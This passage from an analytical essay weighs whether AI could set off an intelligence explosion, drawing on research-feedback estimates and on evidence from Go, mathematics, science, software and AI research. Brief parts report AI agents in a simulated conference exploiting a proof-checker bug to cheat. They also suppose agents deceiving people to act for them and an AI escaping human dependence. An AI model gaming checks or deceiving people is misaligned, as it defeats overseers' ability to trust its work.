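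How much manufactured researchers would speed up AI research depends heavily on how well they can predict a large model's behaviour from a small one. An experiment at a thousandth of the full size uses a thousandth of the computing power. If AI researchers were better than people at learning from small experiments, they could answer more questions with the same chips, and the shortage of experiments would matter less. But if some ideas show their value only at full size, more thinking won't help much.

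### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. In their feedback loop, research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Progress accelerates on its own if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

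1. **From research to algorithms.** They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which gives a strength of about 1.
2. **From algorithms to capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient add 6.5 points.
3. **From capability back to research.** They have almost no direct evidence about this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. Each additional point on the index would need to raise research productivity by about 15%.

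For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15% more productive.

The real effect seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain would be only 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a ninefold gain over the 16 points.

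But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. If the true gain were only twofold, the recent effect would be back to 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

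Crossing the threshold wouldn't prove that an explosion had begun, because the links can weaken again. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two training processes that use equal computing power, training can't become more than twice as efficient, and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later.

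### A century of progress in a decade

Progress could become very fast even without software improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, because companies can also buy more chips. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse rely on this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say that research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They expect the growth of the combined total to jump when AI contributes as much as people do, which is why they predict a century of progress in under a decade.

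The ideas equation, with the economy-wide values of 3.1 for β and 1 for λ, gives a rough idea of how much research this would take. A century of progress at the old rate makes technology about four times as advanced. To achieve that in ten years, research effort would have to average about 170 times its starting level. It would reach that average if it slightly more than doubled every year, ending at about 1,200 times its starting level.

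Growth on that scale could happen. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it would grow 1,200-fold in six years, before counting any improvement in software. MacAskill and Moorhouse also report that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality has been falling by about two-thirds each year.

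The economy would then make a century of progress in a decade, even with β three times as large as λ. The result depends on how long research effort can keep growing so fast after AI matches people. Companies can't triple their spending on chips every year indefinitely, because the size of the economy limits what they can spend. AI could help pay for more chips by raising companies' revenue, much as better farming once fed more inventors. Political opposition could also slow the growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition caused at least 20 American data centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

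MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining that everything since 1925 had happened ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would have fallen three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A real acceleration would probably vary more between fields, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely at first in work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then quickly get better at improving its own algorithms while medicine and most of the economy changed much more slowly.

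## Whether AI minds depend on human civilization

Chollet's smart human in the jungle has a brain but no books, teachers or colleagues. A language model starts in nearly the opposite position. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing, and it then uses search engines, programming languages and other software that people made. Chollet could fairly say that a language model owes even more to civilization than a person does.

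But needing civilization to get started is different from needing it afterwards. Someone whose parents taught her to read doesn't need them in order to read a newspaper. If AI systems are like her, the fact that civilization helped produce them is weak evidence about how fast they could go on to improve.

The extended-mind view applies to AI too, and in one respect a language model is more like Otto than Inga. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, usually stay fixed once people start using it, so it retains nothing from last week's work unless something outside the model stores it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, often keep notes in a file and read them before they resume. An agent meets Clark and Chalmers's four conditions about as well as Otto does if it always consults its file, opens it instantly, relies on what it finds there and wrote the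 entries itself. No person takes part in this, so an AI system can depend heavily on outside aids without depending on people.

Yudkowsky goes further in his reply to Chollet, which MIRI published. He says human civilization taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since it didn't learn from aliens, and he sees no strong reason why an AI couldn't do the same for reasoning and science. His precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a program can tell almost immediately who won, while finding out whether a drug works requires giving it to patients.

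### What AI still needs from people

The most familiar shortage is of training text. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, cites an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models can write more, but some evidence suggests that they get worse when developers carelessly train them on their own output. Such training works better when the system can improve on its first answer before learning from it. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, did this by searching ahead for a better move than its first choice. A similar method could work wherever a computer can check or simulate the result. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the shortage could slow progress without stopping it.

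A deeper worry is that AI may depend on people for concepts. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but no person in 1680 could have done it either. Physicists needed more than two centuries, new mathematics and much better measurements. A fairer test would give the model instruments and a few thousand copies of itself, and nobody knows whether it would succeed.

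Instruments and laboratories are harder to replace than text. Chemical reactions take time, and new chips have to be made in a factory. Yudkowsky suggests that a sufficiently capable AI could escape most of this dependence by designing proteins that fold into shapes it chose and using them to build its own biological machinery. Programs can now design many such proteins, but people still have to make and test them in a laboratory. So this skill hasn't freed AI from the rest of the economy, though no program that has it has yet come close to the general ability Yudkowsky had in mind.

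AI also depends on people for legal authority. An AI system generally can't own a laboratory, sign a contract in its own name or hold a medical licence, so a person or company has to act for it. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a company that gives an agent a budget has already given it much of the authority it needs. An agent could also get people to act for it by paying or deceiving them. The law slows AI down mainly where somebody has to read and approve each decision, and people could change those rules.

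Finally, somebody has to check the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheats. The agents had developed a kind of cumulative culture, but they used it to cheat. The ship's navigators in Hutchins's study caught their mistakes because the people receiving a bearing could recognize a bad one and object. An AI group would need a similar check, and it isn't obvious that people would have to provide it.

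### AI as a new kind of library or market

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that it is a misconception to treat large models as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up thousands of facts about supply and demand in one number, losing most of the detail, and a language model summarizes written culture in a similar way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the people whom AI companies pay to rate answers.

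The cultural technologies on their list work only because individual people can observe the world, revise their ideas and set new goals. If nobody innovated, there would be nothing worth copying. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval" rather than minds. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, an earlier paper by Gopnik and two other psychologists, described language models as efficient imitation engines and compared their ability to discover new tools and unfamiliar causes with children's.

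This description fits a chatbot that drafts cover letters, but it fits newer systems less well. Farrell and colleagues wrote that models simply sample and generate text, with no conception of truth and falsity. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Genewein and colleagues list recent results, including faster methods for multiplying matrices and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. Even if the models produced these by recombining what people had written, that wouldn't distinguish them from people, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe much human innovation in the same way.

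Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle become an agent with abilities like ours. They think comparing AI to print and markets implies that its potential effects are larger, because print and markets helped transform society in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi write that they see the Singularity (a popular name for runaway technological change) as having begun two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution.

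Chollet compares better brains with earlier intelligence-enhancing technologies, such as writing and print. Even if AI is only the next such technology, it could still permanently speed up progress, since economic growth was several times faster after industrialization than before it.

### A social intelligence explosion

James Evans also wrote *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. They start from a similar view of intelligence but expect a much bigger change. They say the usual picture of one machine improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. Instead, they expect billions of people to interact with hundreds of billions of AI agents, and eventually trillions, with intelligence "growing like a city".

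They think earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe keeping grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. In the next jump, an agent facing a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up its own group. People would stay involved in mixed teams, much like the human and AI hybrids Clark expects, and courts, markets and auditors for AI agents would matter as much as the agents.

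Evans and colleagues oversimplify the history when they say that none of the earlier jumps was an upgrade to individual brains. Human brains tripled in size, and in Muthukrishna's simulations bigger brains and richer culture drove each other. It is also unclear how much it matters whether the result is called a society. Yudkowsky says that if a system behaves from the outside as though it is pursuing one coherent goal, it makes little practical difference whether it consists of one agent or a hundred. Thousands of copies working to one plan could fit both Evans's description of a society and Good's description of a single machine. The difference would matter if the copies had conflicting aims, because then they might restrain each other.

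In his 2012 paper "A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out", the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence requires rich, constant interaction with the outside world, so an AI sealed in a computer couldn't improve itself into a superhuman mind. He expects superhuman intelligence to be distributed across a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the Global Brain. His objection works against a sealed machine, but developers now connect AI systems to the internet, laboratories and millions of users. His argument gives a good reason to think that AI needs contact with the world, but whether that contact has to go through people depends on how much robots and automated laboratories can do.

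Like Chollet, Evans and Heylighen think intelligence is social, but they both expect something far beyond present human abilities. A social view of intelligence therefore doesn't imply that AI would leave the pace of progress unchanged.

### Arguments inside a single model

Evans and his co-authors rely heavily on an experiment that two of them helped carry out. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The researchers think these models do well partly because the working resembles a discussion between people with different views.

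The researchers gave 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary models. Another AI model then checked the working for each answer for four features of conversation: questions with answers, changes of viewpoint, conflicts between viewpoints, and attempts to reconcile them. R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same base model, and 21 points more likely to change viewpoint. These comparisons account for R1's longer working.

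A correlation like this can't show that the conversation helps, so Kim and colleagues also changed what happened inside a model. They used a small model that had learned from R1's output, and searched its internal activity for patterns that tend to occur in conversation. They chose one that goes with surprise or sudden realization, as when someone says "Oh!" Then they strengthened or weakened it while the model played an arithmetic game. In this game, the player has to reach a target using given numbers, for example making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. (One answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.)

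| Surprise pattern | Correct answers on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Weakened | 23.8% |
| Unchanged | 27.1% |
| Strengthened | 54.8% |

Strengthening the surprise pattern doubled the score, which is good evidence that the pattern affects reasoning but weaker evidence that conversation does. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, beat strengthening random non-conversational ones by only about 4 percentage points. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its answers far more often, and checking helps even someone working alone. Kim and colleagues estimate that most of the gain didn't come through checking or the three other problem-solving habits they measured, but that part of the gain could have come from anything they didn't measure.

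The way Kim and colleagues count conflicts makes this problem worse. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between viewpoints, although one person would also say it on noticing a slip. When they tested their AI judge on transcripts of real debates with two speakers, it assigned 82% of the words to the right person. A model's reasoning has no real speakers, so nobody can check the judge's answers there.

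In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, only for correct answers in the right format. Its score on the arithmetic game rose from near zero to about 58%, and its output contained more self-questioning and more disagreement with itself, although neither was rewarded. They also trained models on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems before the rewarded practice. With a small Llama model, the dialogue version later reached 40% and the monologue version about 18%. With Qwen, the dialogue version learned faster at first, but a version with no such preparation eventually caught up.

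These experiments used small models doing simple arithmetic, with a second test on spotting false political headlines. Other reasoning models may work differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss follows a very different pattern from R1's. Evans and colleagues say the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems, which is more than the experiments establish. Kim and colleagues are more careful and don't take a position on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a discussion.

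Suppose argument does improve reasoning, even inside one model. Models presumably learned how to argue from human writing, but one that can produce useful disagreement by itself needs other people less than a person does. The social nature of good reasoning would then be a reason to expect AI to become more independent of human society.

### What copying would change

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how AI could form a society of its own. He defined a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general fields. No member has to be cleverer than a person. He thought such a system would be best at problems that divide easily into parts. Fixing a ship's position divides more easily than choosing a chess move.

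People already form large groups, so the case for a faster AI society rests on what AI systems can do that people can't. Yudkowsky points out that every new human has to learn from scratch, whereas software can copy what it knows. He also asks why an AI with a fast, continuous connection to its own tools should progress slowly just because people depend on outside tools. He can accept Chollet's premise that most problem-solving ability lies in tools and dispute only that they have to be tools people share and operate at human speed.

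Genewein and colleagues list the main advantages of digital minds, and most of them remove a limit on how people teach or talk to each other.

| Limit on people | What AI systems could do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training an expert takes decades | Copy a trained system, including its memories | The copies share its mistakes |
| Experience dies with the person | Save a system and restart it later | Its knowledge may be out of date |
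| Speech is slow | Read several books in seconds | Someone still has to collect the facts |
| People learn little from experience they can't describe | Share the changes that learning makes to the weights | It works only between systems with the same design |

Copying makes the largest difference in Henrich's model of net-makers. With his first set of values, a population of 616 is just large enough to maintain its skill. If 616 AI systems each started exactly where the best of the previous generation left off, and then varied as much as human learners do, nothing would be lost in copying and skill would rise by 7 points every generation. A generation could also last months instead of decades.

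The assumption that AI copies vary is essential, because if they all do the same thing, the best is no better than the rest and skill never rises. Copies also make poor voters because they tend to share the same mistakes, like people who have all read the same article. Giving each copy different instructions or experience might help, but Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how much. They think groups of today's AIs often gain by working in parallel, and that specialization within these groups is often superficial.

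Faster communication addresses Yudkowsky's complaint that slow speech stops people from combining their brainpower. Reading a 90,000-word book aloud, for example, takes about ten hours. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, so a large company might need fewer layers of managers. That would weaken Hayek's argument against central planning, although a planner still couldn't learn that a machine was idle if nobody had noticed.

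Copies of an AI model can share what they learn in a way people can't. When a model learns from an example, a program calculates small adjustments to its weights. Several copies can each train on different examples, average their adjustments and all apply the result. If a thousand copies each spent a day on different medical cases, every copy could end up with something close to a thousand days' experience, whereas a thousand doctors would each have one day's experience plus whatever they told one another. Developers already train large models in roughly this way across many chips, but they rarely keep updating models while they are in use. Genewein and colleagues also warn that watching somebody else's decisions may not be enough to learn to make good ones.

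They think these advantages make it plausible that AI's culture would eventually develop much faster than ours. People might then be the slow part of any mixed team. An AI group that consulted people about everything would lose most of its speed, so a company with competitors would have a strong reason to consult people less.

### Whether one group could outgrow the world

If AI systems progress much faster than people, they could do so as part of the world economy or as a small group that outpaces it. The economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008.

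Hanson thinks innovations spread too easily for a small group to outgrow everybody else. Farmers copied other farmers. Britain industrialized first, but other countries bought its machines and learned its methods, and Britain never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output. Hanson also thinks intelligence comes from a huge stock of useful knowledge and methods, not a single trick. One team can invent only a small part of that stock and has to trade for the rest. On this view, an AI company that stopped sharing would fall behind those that continued.

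Hanson agrees with Chollet that progress comes from the whole system, but he expects AI to speed it up enormously. By his estimates, the world economy took more than 200,000 years to double under hunting and gathering, about 900 years under farming, and about 15 under industry. If another change of that size happened, the economy might double in weeks or months.

Yudkowsky replied that trade and imitation work between people because they have much the same kind of brain. Early humans didn't share their better brains with chimpanzees, and chimpanzees couldn't have copied them. AI systems with different designs might be equally unable to use each other's improvements. A group that improves its AI's ability to do research can also use that improvement immediately to find the next one, without telling anybody.

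The part about different designs looks weaker now than it did in 2008. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment used a small Llama model, designed by Meta, that had learned to reason from text written by DeepSeek's R1, which has a different design. The part about secrecy still holds, since a rival can't learn from output it never sees. A company that used its best system only for its own research would be much harder to copy.

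As a rough calculation, suppose one company has 1% of the world's AI chips, and everyone else gets the same software after a delay. To do more AI work than the rest of the world combined, the company needs software more than 99 times as efficient as everyone else's, which is a lead of about 6.6 doublings. Its rivals would have to be more than six and a half years behind if efficiency doubles every year, or more than six and a half months behind if it doubles every month.

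Hanson's argument is therefore strong while progress stays near its past pace, but it weakens if AI research accelerates, as it could if returns to research are above 1. The delay might also shrink, because rivals could use their own AI systems to work out what the leader had done. With a three-month delay and monthly doublings, the leading company would do about 7% of the world's AI work with 1% of the chips, which is still far too little to outgrow everyone else.

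## What has happened where AI was added

Hanson and Yudkowsky had little data to argue about in 2008, when no AI system did work that mattered to a whole field. By late 2026 there was data from Go, mathematics, science, software and AI research. Each field has two gains to measure: how much AI improved or sped up work on particular tasks, and how much more the whole field then produced. The second gain is usually smaller or unknown, for reasons that differ from field to field.

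### Go after AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with the rules of Go and random moves. It improved by repeating four steps.

1. A neural network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. The program searches ahead from the most promising moves. This usually turns up a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
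4. Training adjusts the network so that its first choices get closer to what the search found, and its estimates get closer to the real results.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by 100 games to 0. A version that trained for longer reached a rating of 5,185. According to Beheim, no human has passed 3,900. The standard rating formula implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against that version.

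Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are fixed. A simulated game is the same as a real one, so the program can learn from as many games as its computers can play. Played one after another at an hour each, 4.9 million games would take about 560 years.

The effect on human players was much smaller. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human moves hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017.

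On average, an ordinary move reduced the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less than before. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who hadn't improved, the gain would add up to roughly 18 points. That would be enough to turn an even game into one the player wins about two times in three.

Players also got better at trying something new. Shin and colleagues looked at the first move in each game that made it different from every earlier game on record. Before superhuman AI, this move lost about 0.6 points more than other moves. Afterwards it lost about 0.1 points more, and players departed from known sequences earlier.

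Several checks suggest that the professionals did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the remaining moves had also improved. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. The study had no comparison group of professionals without AI, so other changes in training could explain some of the improvement, though the timing makes AI the obvious main cause.

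Beheim measured how much the mix of opening moves changes from year to year. The mix changed unusually fast in 2018 and then returned to its old pace, and no new families of openings appeared. This is consistent with the other study because Beheim's measure covers only the first few moves. Players seem to have found better ways to continue from openings they already used.

Programs trained without any human games also settled on many of the openings people preferred. So human players had got a lot right, at least about how to start a game of Go, even though the best of them had no chance against the programs. This is good evidence for Chollet's respect for collective problem-solving, but it does little to support the idea that a better mind wouldn't get much further, since AlphaGo Zero had no tradition to draw on.

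People's ability to learn limited how much they gained. Tournament players can't consult a program during a game, so they benefit only from what they can absorb beforehand and then work out at the board. A player who let the program choose every move would immediately play as well as the program, but would no longer contribute anything.

### 722 manuscripts in a day

In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had to withdraw the claim because the model had only found solutions already in print, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

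A year later the claims were much bigger and much better supported. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to something the company considered worth publishing. The article also reports that the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium chatbot.

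Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Mathematicians can check these results without reading the proofs. If each family has one main result, that leaves about 216 that people have to check.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two took from it. The company also revised 14 others. It says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

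Three of the 722 were withdrawn, but experts had not checked them all, so this low number doesn't show that the rest are correct. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, lists several headline results that still needed independent checking, including one on Hilbert's tenth problem (which asks for a general method of deciding whether certain equations have solutions). Some of the proofs also depend on other unverified manuscripts in the collection. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

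A closer look at a smaller set of papers supports his guess. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

### What slows mathematics down now

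Finding a proof used to take longer than checking it, but checking may now take longer. Experts typically need half a year or more to review a proof, according to Scientific American. Suppose a result used to take 18 months to find and six to review. If finding it now takes an afternoon, the whole process becomes only about four times as fast, because the review still takes six months (an example of Amdahl's law). The backlog adds to the delay. At two weeks each, the 216 unformalised results would take one referee more than eight years to review.

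Adding more AI reviewers does not reliably catch errors in the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes another case, in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it before OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it. Similar systems may miss the same errors, so three clean reviews can provide little more assurance than one.

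Lean can remove much of the checking problem, as the most famous result of the year showed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean code. One day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked it:

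- Experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof.
- Several independent programs checked the logic. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false result.

No referee could have read 17 million lines, but people got around that limit in a day, after years of building the tools. This is a good example of Yudkowsky's point that people find ways around bottlenecks.

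But Lean verifies only what is in the code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen later showed that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a real solution, but not the one the paper describes. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

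People still have to understand a proof after it has been verified. Alpöge wrote that he was publishing before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics, and that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A senior mathematician tried to read one of the October papers, on one of his favourite problems, and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, was more positive about the papers he looked at, which he said were better at citing other people's work.

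How much this matters depends on what mathematicians want to do with a theorem. Many published results assume that the Riemann Hypothesis or a more general version of it is true, and a proof makes these results certain even if nobody can follow it. A London number theorist found that an OpenAI proof had simplified his work, although he doesn't know whether anyone understands the proof, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. But methods from one proof often help with quite different problems, and people can't reuse a method they haven't understood. An AI system might be able to, in which case mathematics could keep advancing even where a lack of understanding holds human mathematicians back.

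Companies also hold some results back, which keeps outsiders from building on them. OpenAI said in late October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it.

Nobody has measured whether mathematics as a whole now progresses faster, and a count of papers wouldn't settle it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a survey of AI's role in one area of geometry, describes mathematicians around the world as still trying to digest the October release. But the verified results are hard to reconcile with the claim that minds were never a bottleneck. Mathematicians already had the same libraries and computers and had worked on some of these problems for decades, yet solutions followed quickly once more problem-solving ability became available.

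Chollet could point out that this ability came from civilization. Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, calls the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. She is surely right, but those structures were available to everyone. The proofs seem to have needed both the inherited mathematics and much more thinking, as in the earlier example where output is brain quality times tool quality.

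### More papers from each scientist

In most sciences, no computer can confirm a result, so researchers have studied papers and careers instead. Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became research project leaders more than a year earlier.

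The collective results were less impressive. AI use went with a range of topics about 5% narrower and 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data. If so, the limit is the supply of data, and a scientist with a question nobody has collected data on gains little. (James Evans, who expects a social intelligence explosion, was one of the authors.)

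The threefold difference almost certainly exaggerates how much AI helps a given scientist, since ambitious, well-funded people are probably quicker to adopt it. Most of the period also predates chatbots, so "AI" here often means a specialised program for classifying images or predicting molecules. A tool that can read, plan and write code might spread scientists over more topics.

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that after scientists began using language models for writing, they posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on servers for biology and social science. The gains were largest for scientists likely to find writing in English difficult, so some of the extra papers probably report good research that this difficulty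 would once have held back.

However, editors and busy referees can no longer take polished prose as even weak evidence of careful work, and have to judge a paper by its content. Papers with more sophisticated writing used to be more likely to get into a journal. Among papers that showed signs of AI assistance, the relationship reversed, and more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication.

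The number of new papers has kept rising. ArXiv received 284,486 submissions in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, and submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% above the same months of 2025, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026). Annual growth has therefore risen from an average of about 15% to 30%. But the number of papers is a poor measure of progress, as Chollet complains, so this is not good evidence that progress has begun to accelerate.

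### More code than software

Software has better measures of output than science does, because people can choose whether to use it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed programmers' work from writing code to releasing a product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports their finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

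Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could produce the first gap. If writing code goes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases go up by 30% when coding was about 36% of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing, none of which has to get faster just because there is more code. (This uses the largest figure for coding, so the true share could well be higher.)

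Downloads are harder to interpret. Demand may be the limit, since users have little time and may already have a program that does the job, so a hundred new calendar apps will mostly take users from each other. But total downloads could also stay flat while programs got better, or while people wrote more unreleased software for their own use. The download figures are good evidence that more code hasn't yet brought a matching increase in what people use, but weaker evidence about how much better off users are.

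Programmers aren't reliable judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a reason to be cautious about any company's survey of its own staff.

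### AI's share of AI research

AI research is the most relevant case for the intelligence explosion. The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which is describing its own staff and product. In September 2026, the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company had earlier said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

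Anthropic has also reported finding no sustained doubling in its rate of progress, which is consistent with such a rapid rise. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require half of the work to take no time. The 1.35 figure also assumes that the 26% used to take 26% of the time, but Claude may have taken over the quicker jobs first, in which case the speedup would be smaller.

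The figures also don't show what limits the remaining work. It could be computing power for experiments, the time people spend reviewing Claude's work, or tasks that Claude can't yet do well. A better model might remove the last of these limits within months, but it wouldn't produce more chips by itself.

One small independent test suggests that the weak point is the quality of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

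So the agents could carry out a project, but in these two projects they did not produce findings that specialists would accept. Two is far too few to estimate a success rate. The judges had also spent months on their own answers, which could have made them unusually well informed or unusually hard to please. Stronger models came out within months of the test.

### How long the gains last

Most of these studies cover a few years at most, which can be too short to tell a temporary speed-up from a permanent one. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source software projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that didn't. Development sped up a lot at first in the projects that adopted Cursor, but the gain faded within the period studied. Their code also became more complex and had more potential faults, and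 these problems lasted. The researchers think the build-up of these problems was a major reason for the later slowdown.

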